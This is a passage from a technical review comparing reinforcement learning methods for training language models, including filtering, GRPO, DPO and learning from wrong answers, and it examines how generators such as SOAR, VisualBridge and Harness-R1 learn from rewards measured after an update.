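In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (April 2025), Xiong, Yao and colleagues questioned whether GRPO's popularity came from any real advantage. They trained two models on problems drawn from a set of about 860,000. In each iteration, they sampled four answers to each of 1,024 problems. Their filtering method, RAFT, fine-tunes the current model on the correct answers and then samples again. RAFT++ adds PPO's probability ratio and clipping. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks, in percent.

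| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Reinforce (basic policy gradient, rewards of +1 and −1) | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 48.8 | not reported |

RAFT++ scored within a point of GRPO on both models and higher than PPO. The table has no error bars, so the smallest gaps may be due to chance. Still, the details of each method clearly mattered more than whether it used wrong answers. Adding the ratio and clip together raised RAFT's score by 3.8 points on the Qwen model, but RAFT with only the ratio scored lower than plain RAFT. SEAL's filter uses neither, and adding them would require no extra inner loops.

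The learning curves differed more than the final scores. RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO for about 100 iterations, then slowed, and GRPO overtook it. Over the same period, the entropy of its outputs, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability, fell much faster than GRPO's. Xiong and colleagues conclude that training only on correct answers reduces the variety a model needs to find better answers. When they raised the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28, entropy stayed higher and RAFT++ improved in the later stages.

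The paper also tests which part of GRPO helps. Removing problems on which all four answers were wrong improved Reinforce more than any other single change. Reinforce has no baseline, so on such a problem it makes all four answers less likely without having a correct one to reinforce. GRPO gives all four an advantage of zero, and the paper therefore attributes its lead over Reinforce to skipping these problems. But subtracting each problem's mean reward also reduces the update for an all-wrong group to zero, and that variant didn't raise the reward and moved the model further from its starting point, which complicates the explanation.

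The reward scale matters for self-edits because scoring failures as −1 without a baseline would make the generator less likely to repeat anything it wrote about its hardest passages.

### Learning from wrong answers alone

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained one version of a model only on its correct answers and another only on its wrong ones, by making those wrong answers less likely. Both versions used the 7,500 training problems of the MATH benchmark, with eight sampled answers per problem. The researchers measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 shows how many problems the model can still solve when given 256 attempts. The table gives percentages for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH and on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition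 problems.

| Training signal | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME, pass@1 | AIME, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Both, with correct answers at a weight of 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

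Training on correct answers alone achieved most of GRPO's gain in ordinary accuracy on MATH, but it lowered pass@256 by 5.7 points. Training on wrong answers alone raised accuracy slightly more and did not lower pass@256. The AIME pass@256 figures are weaker evidence because a single problem changes the score by 3.3 points. On a second model, Qwen3-4B with reasoning mode off, training on correct answers alone brought no improvement, while training on wrong answers alone raised MATH accuracy to 94.0%, about the same as the model achieves with reasoning mode on.

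Lowering the probability of wrong answers can work because it raises the probability of alternatives that were already likely under the model, so the model improves if those alternatives are good. The penalty for a mistake also stops once the model no longer makes it, because there are no more samples to penalize, whereas training keeps reinforcing correct answers as long as the model produces them.

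Zhu and colleagues add that the push on a token's score shrinks as the model becomes certain of that token. At a probability of 0.99, it is a hundredth of its maximum. This protects spelling and grammar in a failed text better than the shared advantage might suggest. In their derivation, the push also shrinks for very improbable tokens, but only because their loss uses probabilities. The basic policy gradient uses log-probabilities, so it lacks this second protection and still risks runaway negative updates.

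Both models in the study were already strong at math, and Zhu and colleagues recommend their weighted version for models that start out strong. A generator that has no good alternative to a failed self-edit would gain little from unlearning it.

Some wrong answers are also more useful for training than others. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) found that an extra negative example could improve accuracy ten times as much as an extra positive one during one critical phase of training, and that near-misses mattered. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trains a separate model to produce wrong answers with plausible reasoning, then uses them as negative examples.

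Failed outputs can also contain useful training material. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on 19,000 worked solutions that all ended in a wrong answer. The fine-tuned model scored 31.67 points higher on AIME 2024 than the standard instruction-tuned version, and it trailed a model trained on correct solutions by only 5 to 10%. The solutions came from a dataset of R1 outputs, presumably written by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, so a weaker model could learn even from the failed ones. A generator that imitated its own failures would not be learning from a stronger model.

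### How GRPO found strategies that filtering missed

The most closely matched comparison comes from Abdulsalam and colleagues, whose model rewrites strings of symbols. The rules let a letter expand into a short string, such as b into dff, and the model has to reverse a series of expansions until one letter remains. It writes out each step in an output of at most 256 tokens. Undoing one expansion at a time fits within this limit on the easiest problems, but harder problems require the model to save one to four steps.

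A valid shortcut applies several rules in one step. If ae contracts to c and bc contracts to a, the model can replace bae with a directly. The reward is 1 if the output has the right format and ends in the right letter, even if some steps are invalid. But the researchers know all the rules, so they can classify every step afterwards.

The researchers pretrained a small Transformer on random chains of single-rule steps, then trained it with either GRPO or filtering. Both methods used the same prompts, four outputs per prompt, and the same batch size, optimizer and penalty for drifting from the pretrained model. Filtering kept every successful output. They ran three seeds and tested on 80 new problems, 16 at each of five difficulty levels.

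The pretrained model solved 17.5% of these problems with 1,024 attempts at each, and none at the two hardest levels. Filtering improved faster at first, but GRPO kept improving after filtering leveled off. GRPO solved problems at the two hardest levels within 16 attempts, and its lead was largest on the hardest problems. The paper plots these results as curves and does not give final scores for the two methods.

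GRPO's late gains came from new strategies. Early in training, single-rule steps dominated its successful outputs. Valid shortcuts that combine consecutive rules started to become more common around iteration 5,000 and overtook single-rule steps by about 12,500. By the end, most of the shortcuts it used were ones it had discovered earlier.

Filtering didn't fail for lack of exploration. It also produced many shortcuts, but far more of them broke the rules, and it reused the valid ones less. Abdulsalam and colleagues explain the difference by adding up GRPO's advantages over the outputs that contain some feature. If $n$ of $G$ outputs succeed, and the feature appears in $k^+$ of the successes and $k^-$ of the failures, the total is

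$$\sqrt{n(G-n)}\left(\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n}\right).$$

A positive total makes the feature more likely. Suppose the generator writes four lists about the Ansel Bridge, all four contain the same false line, and only one passes. The passing list has an advantage of 1.73 and the others have −0.58 each, so the total for the false line is zero. A filter would make the line more likely, because it trains only on the passing list.

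Because this difference shrinks as the number of samples grows, the result is especially relevant to self-edits, for which batches are small.

The experiment doesn't rule out that filtering may have leveled off because it used its updates on easy problems, rather than because it discarded failures. When all four outputs for a prompt succeed, filtering trains on all of them, while GRPO skips the prompt.

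GRPO also needed suitable pretraining. Models trained with it never reliably developed valid shortcuts when the pretraining chains contained few runs of consecutive contractions, even if they contained many contractions overall. Qwen3-4B trained with GRPO also found valid shortcuts in a follow-up on simplifying logic circuits, but the researchers didn't run filtering on that task.

### Equal numbers of samples

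Chaudhry tested the alternative explanation. He registered his hypotheses before training, then compared GRPO with filtering on problems that ask for one number, such as the median of a range of integers after several filters and transformations. The model was Qwen3-4B-Base with LoRA. Filtering sampled 192 answers per problem from the untrained model, kept all the correct ones and fine-tuned on them for several epochs. GRPO made 300 updates with 64 answers each. On two of the three sets of training problems, each method sampled 19,200 answers in total. Filtering also had the benefit of a search over 27 combinations of settings and problem sets, while GRPO ran with a single set of settings from earlier work.

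The table gives accuracy on 300 test problems, averaged over three seeds. The untrained model scored 67.3%.

| Training problems | Filtering (%) | GRPO (%) | GRPO's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 65.9 | 74.3 | 8.4 |
| 100 of mixed difficulty | 69.6 | 78.8 | 9.2 |
| 73 of those 100 that the untrained model sometimes solved | 66.9 | 77.8 | 10.9 |

The set of 73 problems leaves out those on which all or none of eight trial answers were correct, which GRPO would skip, at least at the start. If GRPO did better only because it skips these problems, removing them should have let filtering catch up. Chaudhry had predicted that this would close most of the gap, but filtering scored 2.7 points lower on the 73 problems than on the full mixed set. Choosing better prompts therefore doesn't explain GRPO's lead, at least on this task.

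Fresh samples account for part of the 10.9-point gap. Three rounds of filtering, each with new answers from the latest model, reached 70.1% on the 73 problems, closing the gap by 3.2 points. That figure is uncertain because testing the same model on a different machine could change its score by as much as 2.3 points. The rest of the gap could come from learning from failures, from sampling 300 times instead of three, or from GRPO's higher learning rate.

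Most of GRPO's gain on the mixed and 73-problem sets came from hard problems. The untrained model solved 29.0% of the hard test problems, the filtered models solved 23.3 to 29.7%, and the GRPO models solved 40.7 to 58.0%. This is consistent with the small share of hard problems in the filter's training data. Chaudhry suggests that capping the number of answers kept per problem might narrow the gap. SEAL applies such a cap by keeping one self-edit per passage, so its filter may lose less than this one did.

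GRPO did not extend the range of problems the model could solve. With 64 attempts per problem, the untrained model already solved 98% of 100 sampled problems, and the GRPO models solved about 96%. But on the rewriting task, GRPO solved problems that had gone unsolved in over a thousand attempts. The difference between the tasks may explain this, since the untrained model could already solve nearly all of the sampled problems, which left few new ones for GRPO to solve.

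### A comparison on agents

*RSIFlow* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system in which one model repeatedly improves an agent that writes code, uses tools and answers questions by searching. It can do this by retraining the agent, either with SFT on successful attempts or with GRPO. The paper compares these two options, although the agent doesn't write self-edits.

With Qwen3-4B, the agent completed 356 of 744 test tasks after SFT and 368 after GRPO. The 1.6-point difference is smaller than its standard error, which would be about 2.6 points if all the results were independent. GRPO used at least 1,162 million tokens to collect its training data, compared with 257 million for SFT. The paper's main results, from separate runs, are also close. SFT averaged 41.1% and GRPO 41.4% with Qwen3-4B, while SFT averaged 51.8% and GRPO 51.5% with Qwen3-8B.

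As Zhang and colleagues point out, the SFT run with 356 successes drew on 1,200 tasks, while the GRPO run with 368 drew on 3,000. GRPO also sampled only two attempts per task, so it learned nothing from tasks where both succeeded or both failed. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about which method learns more from the same data, but it shows that GRPO can use more than four times as much sampling as SFT for a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

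### Methods between filtering and GRPO

Some methods recover part of what filtering discards without using full policy gradients. All of them can use scores the inner loop already returns.

Reward-weighted SFT keeps the size of each improvement. It minimizes

$$-\sum_j w_j \log p_\theta(e_j \mid C), \qquad w_j \ge 0,$$

where the weight $w_j$ grows with the score. If five copies answer 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 questions correctly and the starting score was 5, weighting by improvement gives the first three self-edits shares of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The other two get nothing. Another choice is $w_j \propto \exp(r_j/T)$, where the temperature $T$ sets how strongly the method favors the best. At $T = 1$, with the reward counted in correct answers, the best self-edit gets 64% of the weight and the next gets 23%. A very low temperature reproduces the best-of-five filter, and a very high one imitates all five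 equally.

The first step of reward-weighted SFT is a basic policy gradient step with $w_j$ as the reward. No weight is negative, so the method never directly lowers the probability of a failed self-edit. It also uses the size of each score without correcting for noise, which accounts for much of that size on a five-question test.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs and so uses failures. Given a better self-edit $e^+$ and a worse one $e^-$ for the same passage, it minimizes

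$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{p_\theta(e^+ \mid C)}{p_{\text{ref}}(e^+ \mid C)} - \beta \log\frac{p_\theta(e^- \mid C)}{p_{\text{ref}}(e^- \mid C)}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is usually the model before training and $\beta$ controls how far the two may separate. The update raises the better text and lowers the worse one, and it fades as the gap between them grows. But the loss depends only on that gap, so DPO can reduce it even while both texts become less likely.

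Five self-edits with different scores give ten pairs, which preserve the whole ranking. DPO treats a pair that scored 8 and 4 the same as a pair that scored 8 and 7, so it discards the size of the difference. A trainer could use only self-edit pairs with a wide gap, because chance is less likely to have reversed their order. Xiong and colleagues cite earlier work that kept only the top- and bottom-ranked responses for this reason. In their own comparison, iterative DPO finished 3.5 points behind plain RAFT, so using failures in pairs doesn't guarantee better results than ignoring them.

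Zhoubian, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *ReST-RL*, filter before GRPO instead of replacing it. In each round, the model writes several solutions per problem. The trainer drops problems whose rewards vary too little to teach GRPO anything. For problems with at least one good solution, it takes the first lines of the best one, adds them to the prompt and has GRPO train the model to continue from there. The model doesn't imitate the saved lines. They give it a head start, so that it reaches high rewards more often and can learn from the differences between its continuations. The method favors short openings. Line $j$ of a solution with $|A|$ lines becomes the stopping point with probability

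$$\frac{1-\alpha}{1-\alpha^{|A|}}\,\alpha^{\,j-1}, \qquad 0<\alpha<1.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the opening of the four-line list about the Ansel Bridge would be one line long 53% of the time and two lines 27% of the time. Zhoubian and colleagues report better results on programming benchmarks than with plain GRPO or with a combination of ReST and DPO.

Lists of implications would suit this approach because they divide naturally into lines. The first step, filtering for high reward variance, fits less well. Programs that pass and fail the same tests always get the same reward, so varied rewards mean that some programs were better. Self-edits can get different scores even when they are equally good, so the filter would favor the passages with the noisiest scores. The trainer would also have to run an inner loop for every self-edit in the screening round before GRPO's first update.

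### When each score takes a fine-tuning run

The experiments above used far more scores than SEAL could feasibly collect. SEAL's 1,500 inner loops would supply enough scores for only 23 of Chaudhry's 300 GRPO updates, and his learning rate was warming up until update 30. In Xiong and colleagues' experiments, RAFT++ led for about 100 iterations, or some 410,000 scored answers.

Filtering also led early in the rewriting experiment. With a budget like SEAL's, training may end before GRPO overtakes filtering. This is the best argument from these studies for SEAL's choice of method, and it doesn't depend on GRPO being unstable. The main evidence against it is Chaudhry's result, in which GRPO won with equal numbers of samples. But he tested both methods only at the end of training, so it's unknown from his results which was ahead after 1,500 samples.

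Failures are also harder to interpret for self-edits than for counting problems, where an answer is wrong because of what the model wrote. A self-edit can fail because its learning rate was too high, because its training data were bad, or because the fine-tuning run or the choice of questions was unlucky. Suppose the generator writes an excellent list about the Ansel Bridge but sets a learning rate that ruins the fine-tuned copy. GRPO would give every token the same negative advantage, although only the learning rate was wrong. Filtering makes the opposite error when good settings rescue a poor list, because it imitates the list along with the settings.

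How much this matters depends on what the self-edit contains. SEAL's passage self-edits contain no settings, so the generator can't have caused a bad learning rate. Its puzzle self-edits contain only settings. The Carnegie Mellon templates combine settings with instructions, so their failures are the hardest to explain.

Noise makes successes ambiguous too, and whether a success or a failure is more informative depends on how common success is. Suppose half the self-edits are good. If good ones pass 30% of the time and bad ones 5%, a self-edit that passes has an 86% chance of being good, but one that fails has only a 58% chance of being bad. Filtering then loses little by ignoring failures. If good ones pass 95% of the time and bad ones 70%, a self-edit that fails has an 86% chance of being bad, while one that passes has only a 58% chance of being good. SEAL's puzzle generator failed on most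 attempts before training and succeeded on most afterwards, so its failures probably became more informative.

Near-misses may be less useful for self-edits than for mathematics, because changing one line of a list may change the score by only one answer, which could happen by chance.

A trainer could separate bad settings from bad data by testing every combination of the two. Three lists and three sets of training settings make nine inner loops. Averaging each list's score over the three sets of settings shows which list is best, and averaging each set's score over the three lists shows which settings are best. GRPO could then give the two parts of a self-edit separate advantages. The drawback is less variety, since nine independent self-edits would include nine different lists for the same number of inner loops.

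The loss of variety that Zhu and colleagues measured matters more during training than afterward. Once trained, a system like SEAL writes and applies one self-edit per passage, which corresponds to pass@1, and training on correct answers alone did almost as well as GRPO on that measure. During training, however, each new round can select only from what the generator still writes. A trainer could therefore start with filtering while successes are rare and the generator's output is still varied, then switch to a method that uses failures once most self-edits pass.

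## Generators trained by policy gradient on results after the update

Three systems from 2026 train a generator by policy gradient on results measured after its output takes effect. SOAR, from MIT, Meta and New York University, trains a language model to write practice problems for another model. VisualBridge, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, learns which changes to make to a forecasting model's training data. Harness-R1, from the same university and the company Xiaohongshu, learns to patch the software around a language model. Unlike SEAL, all three keep the generator separate from the model it is meant to improve.

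### A teacher that writes practice problems

In *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) designed SOAR for problems too hard for ordinary reinforcement learning. They drew 128 answers per problem from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and kept only the problems for which all 128 were wrong. This left 719 problems from MATH and 1,428 from HARP, another collection of competition mathematics. They used half of each set for training and half for testing.

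SOAR starts with two copies of the model, a teacher and a student. The teacher writes problems with answers. It never sees the hard problems, and its prompt is the same every time. One update of the teacher works like this:

1. The teacher writes 256 problems, which the software divides into four sets of 64.
2. A copy of the student trains on each set by reinforcement learning for ten steps, with eight problems per step. SOAR repeats this four times for every set, starting from the same student.
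3. Each trained copy answers 64 of the hard training problems. A set's reward is the average gain in accuracy over the student before training.
4. The software discards the trained copies and updates the teacher on the four rewards. All 64 problems in a set share the same one.

The update uses RLOO, short for REINFORCE leave-one-out, a policy gradient method that compares each reward with the average of the others in its group:

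$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{g-1}\sum_{j \ne i} R_j = \frac{g}{g-1}\big(R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_g)\big).$$

RLOO therefore makes the same comparison as GRPO but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If four sets raise accuracy by 3, 1, 1 and −1 points, their advantages are 2.67, 0, 0 and −2.67. A near-tie thus influences the teacher much less than a clear win.

SOAR does 16 student runs per update, or 3,200 over the full 200 updates, about twice SEAL's 1,500 inner loops. The paper's settings also list a teacher batch size of two, which may double the total. Each run takes far more compute than one of SEAL's because the student must write many solutions to each practice problem. A full SOAR run occupied 32 data-center GPUs for 48 to 60 hours, or 1,536 to 1,920 GPU-hours, while SEAL's two rounds on passages took about 24 GPU-hours.

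### How much the teacher's training helped

Sundaram and colleagues tested the problems by training fresh students on them together with the hard training problems. The table gives pass@32 on the hard test problems, in percent, with standard deviations across runs.

| Practice problems | MATH | HARP |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no training at all | 7.5 ± 1.3 | 6.4 ± 0.0 |
| None, only the hard problems | 9.6 ± 2.6 | 8.2 ± 1.0 |
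| From a teacher rewarded for moderate difficulty | 14.1 ± 7.5 | 9.6 ± 2.1 |
| From SOAR's trained teacher | 19.1 ± 3.7 | 11.2 ± 1.7 |
| 128 human-written MATH problems | 21.8 ± 0.9 | 11.9 ± 0.9 |
| All 6,750 MATH training problems | 22.0 ± 2.4 | 16.2 ± 0.4 |

Training with SOAR's problems doubled pass@32 on MATH compared with training on the hard problems alone, and did nearly as well as training with the same number of human-written problems. The model still failed on most of the hard problems, and its accuracy with a single attempt rose only from 0.5% to 1.6%. Training directly on the hard problems with four times as many attempts at each reached a pass@32 of 12.4%.

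These gains come partly from having easier problems at all and partly from training the teacher. The fairer test of the policy gradient is a comparison with problems from the untrained teacher, which the paper plots but doesn't tabulate. On MATH and HARP, students of the trained teacher performed about as well as the luckier students of the untrained one, and on MATH they did so more consistently. On OlympiadBench, which the teacher was never trained for, the two groups overlapped more. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that the untrained model could already write useful problems and that training made it do so more reliably.

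The paper also reports similar results, 18.9% on MATH and 12.3% on HARP, for the sets that improved the student during training. But those figures come only from runs that made repeated progress. The trained teacher's figures cover all four runs per dataset, so they are a better measure of how dependable the method is.

The teacher rewarded for moderate difficulty shows that the policy gradient was not the main source of instability here. It was trained with the same RLOO procedure and settings, but its reward was the student's failure rate on the new problems, or zero for a problem the student never solved. That reward rose smoothly while the problems became less varied. Their Vendi score, which estimates the number of distinct items in a collection, fell to 10.8, from 34.9 for the untrained teacher. SOAR's teachers kept scores of 32.0 and 34.7. One of the three teachers trained for moderate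 difficulty produced problems that improved students' results little or not at all on any benchmark.

A student probably learns little from a set of 64 near-copies, so SOAR's reward may favor variety by itself. The Carnegie Mellon filter instead evaluated each template separately, and variety collapsed within two rounds. SOAR's small, noisy updates may also have changed the teacher too little to reduce its variety much.

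SOAR's reward also selected for something other than correctness. Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as a judge, rated the answers correct for only 36.5% of the problems from SOAR's trained teacher, compared with 55.5% for the teacher rewarded for moderate difficulty. A filter that kept only problems with correct answers would have discarded most of the SOAR teacher's problems, even though they worked better than the other teacher's.

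When SOAR's teacher wrote the question and the answer in separate turns, its reward soon stopped rising, and students reached only 8 to 11% at pass@32 on MATH. In early trials, teachers that saw example problems often copied them. On HARP, the researchers evaluated the teacher at update 170 instead of 200 because the reward had begun to decline at that point in initial runs. They had also tried several learning rates, set sizes and other settings before the main runs.

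### Holding the student still

SOAR returns to the same student after every update, so its rewards stay comparable over time, whereas SEAL's can become outdated. A student that never improves would eventually limit the teacher's progress, so SOAR occasionally replaces it. When the average reward of the last three updates exceeds 0.01, SOAR takes the set with the highest reward and, from the students trained on it, promotes the one with the median score to be the new starting point. No run had more than four promotions.

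Promotions show how changing the student affects rewards. In one HARP run, the reward fluctuated at first, then rose steadily from update 18 to 27 and triggered a promotion. It then dropped because the new student learned less from the old problems, and it did not rise steadily again until updates 80 to 86. The teacher took more than fifty updates to adapt to a single change of student. If SEAL's rewards shifted in a similar way after each update, a policy gradient would have had to follow a target that kept changing. SEAL's changes may have been much smaller, though, since a student is promoted because its performance has changed.

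SOAR's teacher could not detect the change directly, because its prompt contains nothing about the student. An older framework, *Reinforcement Teaching* (Lewandowski, Muslimani and colleagues, 2022), gives the teacher that information by treating the student's weights as the state of the environment and summarizing them through a sample of the student's inputs and outputs. The teacher makes many decisions during one student's training, such as which task comes next. A reward only for reaching a target score would not show which decisions helped, so the framework adds a reward equal to the change in the student's performance after each one. Over a training run, these changes sum to the final performance minus the initial one, and adding them does not change the best policy. SOAR also rewards progress, but subtracting the student's earlier accuracy affects only promotion decisions, not the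 teacher's update. All four sets start from the same student and are scored on the same questions, so the earlier accuracy cancels when RLOO compares them.

*CompassPlay* (2026), whose own method scores each problem from gradients instead of student runs, independently reimplemented SOAR as a baseline on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. This version resembled SEAL in using one set of weights as both teacher and student, so every update to the teacher also changed the student. After 20 updates and 109 GPU-hours, average accuracy had fallen from 46.6% to 42.2% on coding and from 40.5% to 33.2% on mathematics.

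That decline is consistent with the idea that shared weights cause trouble, but the evidence is weak. It comes from one run with five acknowledged differences from the published recipe, including a different algorithm for training the student. The run also ended after fewer updates than the HARP run above needed to promote its first student. The reimplementation does show how little information each update contains. Its 256 problems received only two to four distinct rewards, so a good problem in a poor set was penalized along with the rest.

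Using a fixed student also has a drawback. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) trained tutoring models of 4 to 27 billion parameters on how much a frozen language model learned from them. It warns that a tutor may adapt to one student's particular mistakes, and suggests training with several students. A self-edit generator trained on one frozen model might likewise write lists that teach that model more than they teach others.

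### Measuring small differences

SOAR's rewards are small. Its promotion threshold, an average gain of 0.01 on 64 questions, is about two thirds of one correct answer. Averaging four student runs halves the error due to randomness in training, which makes such a gain easier to detect. It also lets the reward change in steps of 1/256, much finer than SEAL's. SOAR compares four sets of problems written from the same prompt, so it has no equivalent of a lucky passage that pushes the generator towards the passage's topic, such as ferries.

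VisualBridge reduces noise by making its comparisons as similar as possible. Yuan, Xie and Wang (2026), in *Image Synthesis as an Intermediate for Controllable Time Series Generation*, use it to create extra training data for a small forecasting model that has only the first fifth of its usual data. A language model fills in a fixed form describing a plot of each stretch of data. The policy has seven possible actions. It can strengthen or weaken the trend, the seasonality or the volatility by one level, or leave the form unchanged. An image model draws a plot from the resulting form, and software converts the curve back into numbers. The system then mixes 10% of the new sequence with 90% of the original, which limits the damage from a bad edit.

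The policy multiplies 21 descriptors of the data by a table of about 150 weights to get a probability for each action. GRPO trains it on groups of up to four actions, one of which is always to make no edit.

To score an action, VisualBridge trains small proxy forecasters and tests them on later data. The forecaster trained with the edited data and the one trained with unedited generated data start from the same weights and see the same original data in the same order. If each test error has variance $v$ and the two have correlation $\rho$, their difference has variance

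$$2v(1-\rho).$$

At a correlation of 0.9, this variance is a tenth of that for two independent runs. Achieving the same reduction with independent runs would take ten repetitions of each. SEAL could use the same method without extra compute by keeping the random seeds the same for every self-edit on a passage. The benefit might be smaller, because training runs on lists of different lengths soon differ.

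VisualBridge repeats the comparison on three folds, which are successive periods of the training data, and penalizes edits that help in only some of them:

$$R(u) = \text{mean}_f\, r_f(u) - 0.5\,\text{std}_f\, r_f(u),$$

where $r_f(u)$ is the reward of edit $u$ on fold $f$. An edit that earns 0.3 on every fold keeps its 0.3. One that earns 0.9, 0 and 0 has the same mean, but its reward drops to about 0.09. For self-edits, a trainer could divide a longer document's questions into folds and penalize a list that helps with only one group of them. With SEAL's five questions per passage, the folds would be too small to mean much.

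Including the unedited model in each group also weakens GRPO's reinforcement of the least harmful edit when every edit does harm. Suppose three edits have rewards of −1, −2 and −3. In a group of only these three, the first gets an advantage of 1.22. Adding the unedited model, with a reward of zero, lowers that to 0.45, because the first edit is no longer the best of the group. SEAL's trainer could add the unedited model to each group, since it needs to measure that model's score only once per passage until the weights change.

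The finished system reduced squared forecasting error by 1 to 7% on all eight datasets compared with using no extra data. The repeated runs varied the generated data but kept one random seed for the final forecaster, so they leave out part of the uncertainty. The gains also include the effect of a later step, separate from the policy, that generates variations of the accepted sequences.

After training, VisualBridge chooses an edit for each stretch of data by adding the edit's average past reward to 0.02 times the logarithm of its probability under the GRPO-trained policy. If the policy makes one edit ten times as likely as another, the likelier edit's score rises by about 0.05 relative to the other's. Cutting both error measures by 1% raises the reward by about 0.15 before penalties. Past rewards therefore largely determine the choice, and the policy's preferences matter mainly when edits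 have similar average rewards, though the policy also influences which edits the system tests during training.

Yuan and colleagues tested this with a version that proposed edits at random but still selected among them by past reward. The version with GRPO had lower error on all four datasets in the comparison. They show the results in a bar chart without error margins, so it's hard to judge the size of the advantage. The random version is also not filtered behavior cloning, because no model is trained to imitate the selected edits.

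### Rewards without a training run

*Harness-R1* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate 9-billion-parameter model, the engineer, to patch the harness of an agent based on Qwen3.5-9B, without fine-tuning the agent. A harness is the software that assembles a language model's prompt, passes its actions to tools and returns the results. The engineer reads the agent's failures on a batch of tasks and writes a code patch. The agent then attempts the whole batch again, including tasks it had completed before, and the average change in its score is the reward. Invalid patches and patches that change nothing get a reward of zero.

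The agent's weights never change, so this reward requires no inner training run and the learner doesn't drift. Computing it still takes many reruns. GRPO scored eight patches for each of roughly 1,500 packets, so one pass through them would take up to 12,000 reruns of a batch. At SEAL's speed, that many inner loops would take four days.

Before GRPO, Shao and colleagues trained the engineer with SFT on about 1,000 patches written by GPT-5.5. They ran each candidate patch on the frozen agent and kept at most one per packet that worked and did not lower the score. This warm start probably matters for code, because a model without one may write only invalid patches, which would leave GRPO without a training signal.

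SOAR deals with malformed outputs by having the teacher write again until it has enough problems in the right format, before any student trains on them. Discarding the failures changes the distribution that the samples come from, but not RLOO's gradient. If the teacher writes an acceptable output with probability $\pi_0(S)$, an accepted output $z$ has probability $\pi(z) = \pi_0(z)/\pi_0(S)$, so

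$$\sum_i A_i \nabla \log \pi(z_i) = \sum_i A_i \nabla \log \pi_0(z_i) - \Big(\sum_i A_i\Big)\nabla \log \pi_0(S),$$

and the last term disappears because RLOO's advantages add up to zero. A self-edit trainer could likewise reject unreadable lists or impossible settings before paying for an inner loop. With plain REINFORCE, the extra term would remain.

The table shows the percentage of tasks the agent completed on three benchmarks: household tasks in a text world (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and database queries (DBBench).

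| Engineer | ALFWorld | WebShop | DBBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6 | 31.2 | 61.0 | 44.3 |
| GPT-5.5, prompted | 43.2 | 36.6 | 64.0 | 47.9 |
| After SFT only | 39.4 | 38.6 | 61.3 | 46.4 |
| After SFT and GRPO | 53.2 | 42.2 | 65.3 | 53.6 |

After SFT, the engineer was slightly worse on average than the model it imitated, but after GRPO it was much better than that model. Nearly two thirds of GRPO's gain came from ALFWorld, where the score rose by 13.8 points on 500 tasks, far more than chance would explain. The gains on the other two benchmarks were about four points each, which is close to one standard error if the tasks count as independent trials.

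Since the reward comes from the tasks that supplied the failures, a patch could score well by fitting only those tasks. Shao and colleagues checked this by giving the engineer ten failures from each benchmark and testing its patches on 1,270 other tasks. Success rose by 8.9 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 across three samples of failures. The patches evidently fixed general problems, though Shao and colleagues still suggest adding held-out tasks to the reward. When they later fine-tuned the agent itself, they trained a new engineer for it, which raised the average from 59.2% to 64.2%.

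### Other settings were easier

The table compares the conditions under which each generator learned.

| | SEAL, passages | SOAR | VisualBridge | Harness-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What training updates | The model that also learns from the self-edits | The teacher; the student changes only at promotions | About 150 weights that choose an edit | The engineer; the agent is frozen |
| Work behind one reward | Three LoRA runs | Four short reinforcement learning runs | Training small forecasters on three folds | Running the agent on a batch of tasks |
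| Noise reduction | Average of three runs | Average of four runs, 64 questions in each | Matched runs, a no-edit control and a penalty for variation | Rerunning the whole batch |
| Warm start | None | None | None | SFT on about 1,000 filtered patches |
| Comparison with filtering | Filtering is the method | None | Partial: random proposals, selected by reward | Partial: SFT on another model's patches |

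These results are consistent with SEAL's report that PPO and GRPO were unstable, because none of the systems trains a model on its own passages while the same weights write the self-edits. But they do show that a policy gradient can learn from results measured after an update. SOAR is the strongest evidence, because its generator is a full language model writing free text and each of its rewards requires real training runs. VisualBridge is weaker evidence about language models, since a policy that chooses among seven edits with 150 weights has few ways to collapse. Harness-R1 shows that GRPO can train a model to write long, fragile outputs when the rewards come from a system that stays fixed.

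They also don't show whether a policy gradient was the better choice. SOAR has no version in which the teacher imitates its best sets, although the same student runs could have supplied the data. Sundaram and colleagues mention SEAL's use of ReST-EM but don't compare against it. Harness-R1's SFT stage is a form of filtered behavior cloning, but the patches came from GPT-5.5 and the engineer had only one round of training on them. GRPO then started from the SFT engineer and had more data and fresh samples. A fair test would give the SFT engineer as many reruns as GRPO had and train it to imitate its own best patches.

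We also can't tell from three published successes how often such training fails, because a team whose runs collapse may switch methods and mention the collapse in a single sentence, as SEAL's team did.

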